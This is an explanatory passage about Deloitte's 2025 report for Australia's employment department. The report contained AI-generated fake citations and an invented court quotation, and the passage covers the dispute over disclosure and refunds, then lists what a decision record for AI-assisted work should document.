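In December 2024 Australia's employment department gave the consultancy Deloitte a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books and an article that did not exist. It also got the title of a real article wrong and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

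Neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department noticed the errors. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, writes that Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, found them when he saw a colleague credited with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He alerted the press, and a journalist's questions reached Deloitte and the department on 22 August.

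Deloitte explained the citation errors in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025). The client had agreed to one use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. But at the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a court case summary and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte attributed the citation errors to this second use. It said the staff had received training and had reviewed the AI's output, but had not caught every mistake.

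The letter claimed that the client knew the cause of the errors, but in its reply, published by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the client said that Deloitte had never told it that generative AI was the cause. In October the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier assurance that staff had reviewed the output as company policy required.

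Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, so taxpayers still paid roughly A$342,000 for the report. The firm maintained that its findings were unaffected, and the client kept the recommendations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected version in October 2025 and replaced it with another in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

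The Deloitte partner in charge of the report was leaving the firm by December 2025, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), and the department's most senior official believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff, though she did not know how many. The partner is not a clear case of a moral crumple zone, because someone who runs a project can usually have every reference looked up. The term might fit a junior employee if the firm gave her an hour to format hundreds of footnotes and then punished her. The published letters do not show whether that happened.

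It can also be hard to assign responsibility when a group contains several companies. A Canadian province received a Deloitte report with similar problems, and someone complained to the province's accounting regulator. Canadian Accountant reports that the regulator declined to investigate because the province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., not Deloitte LLP.

### What a decision record must contain

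The Australian dispute over who knew what would have been easy to settle if both sides had recorded each AI tool, its task and the person who approved it. The pump maker would need a fuller record for the failed purchase.

| Entry in the record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The mandate, and who approved each change to it | Who told the system what to look for |
| The supplier, model version, settings and instructions | Whether the product or the company's set-up caused the miss |
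| The documents supplied, and any known gaps | Whether the system ever received the customer's contract |
| Every original answer, including those that nobody used | Whether someone selected a favourable one |
| What each reviewer read, how long it took and what she changed | Whether the sign-off involved a real check |
| Who could stop the process, and any objections | Whether someone raised the problem and was overruled |
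| The alternatives, the reasons and dated forecasts | Whether the directors used their own judgement |
| Who gave final approval, when, and what they knew about the use of AI | Who took the decision, and on what basis |

People have to make these entries at the time. Once the customer has left, everyone involved will remember the risk differently, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model, which would make it impossible to rerun the review. A signature alone is weak evidence because it shows that the supervisor approved the report but not that she read it.

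A fuller record has disadvantages. Opponents in a lawsuit may obtain it, and a careless transcript can expose confidential legal advice. Directors who know that software is recording every word may also voice fewer doubts. The company can reduce these problems by recording decisions, reasons and objections instead of whole conversations. New guidance from Britain's Chartered Governance Institute covers who owns meeting records and how long to keep them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Governance* (2026). The EU requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for six months, which would be far too short for an acquisition. If the board expects to know after three years whether the purchase worked, the company should keep the record at least that long, and then until the time limit for legal claims has passed.
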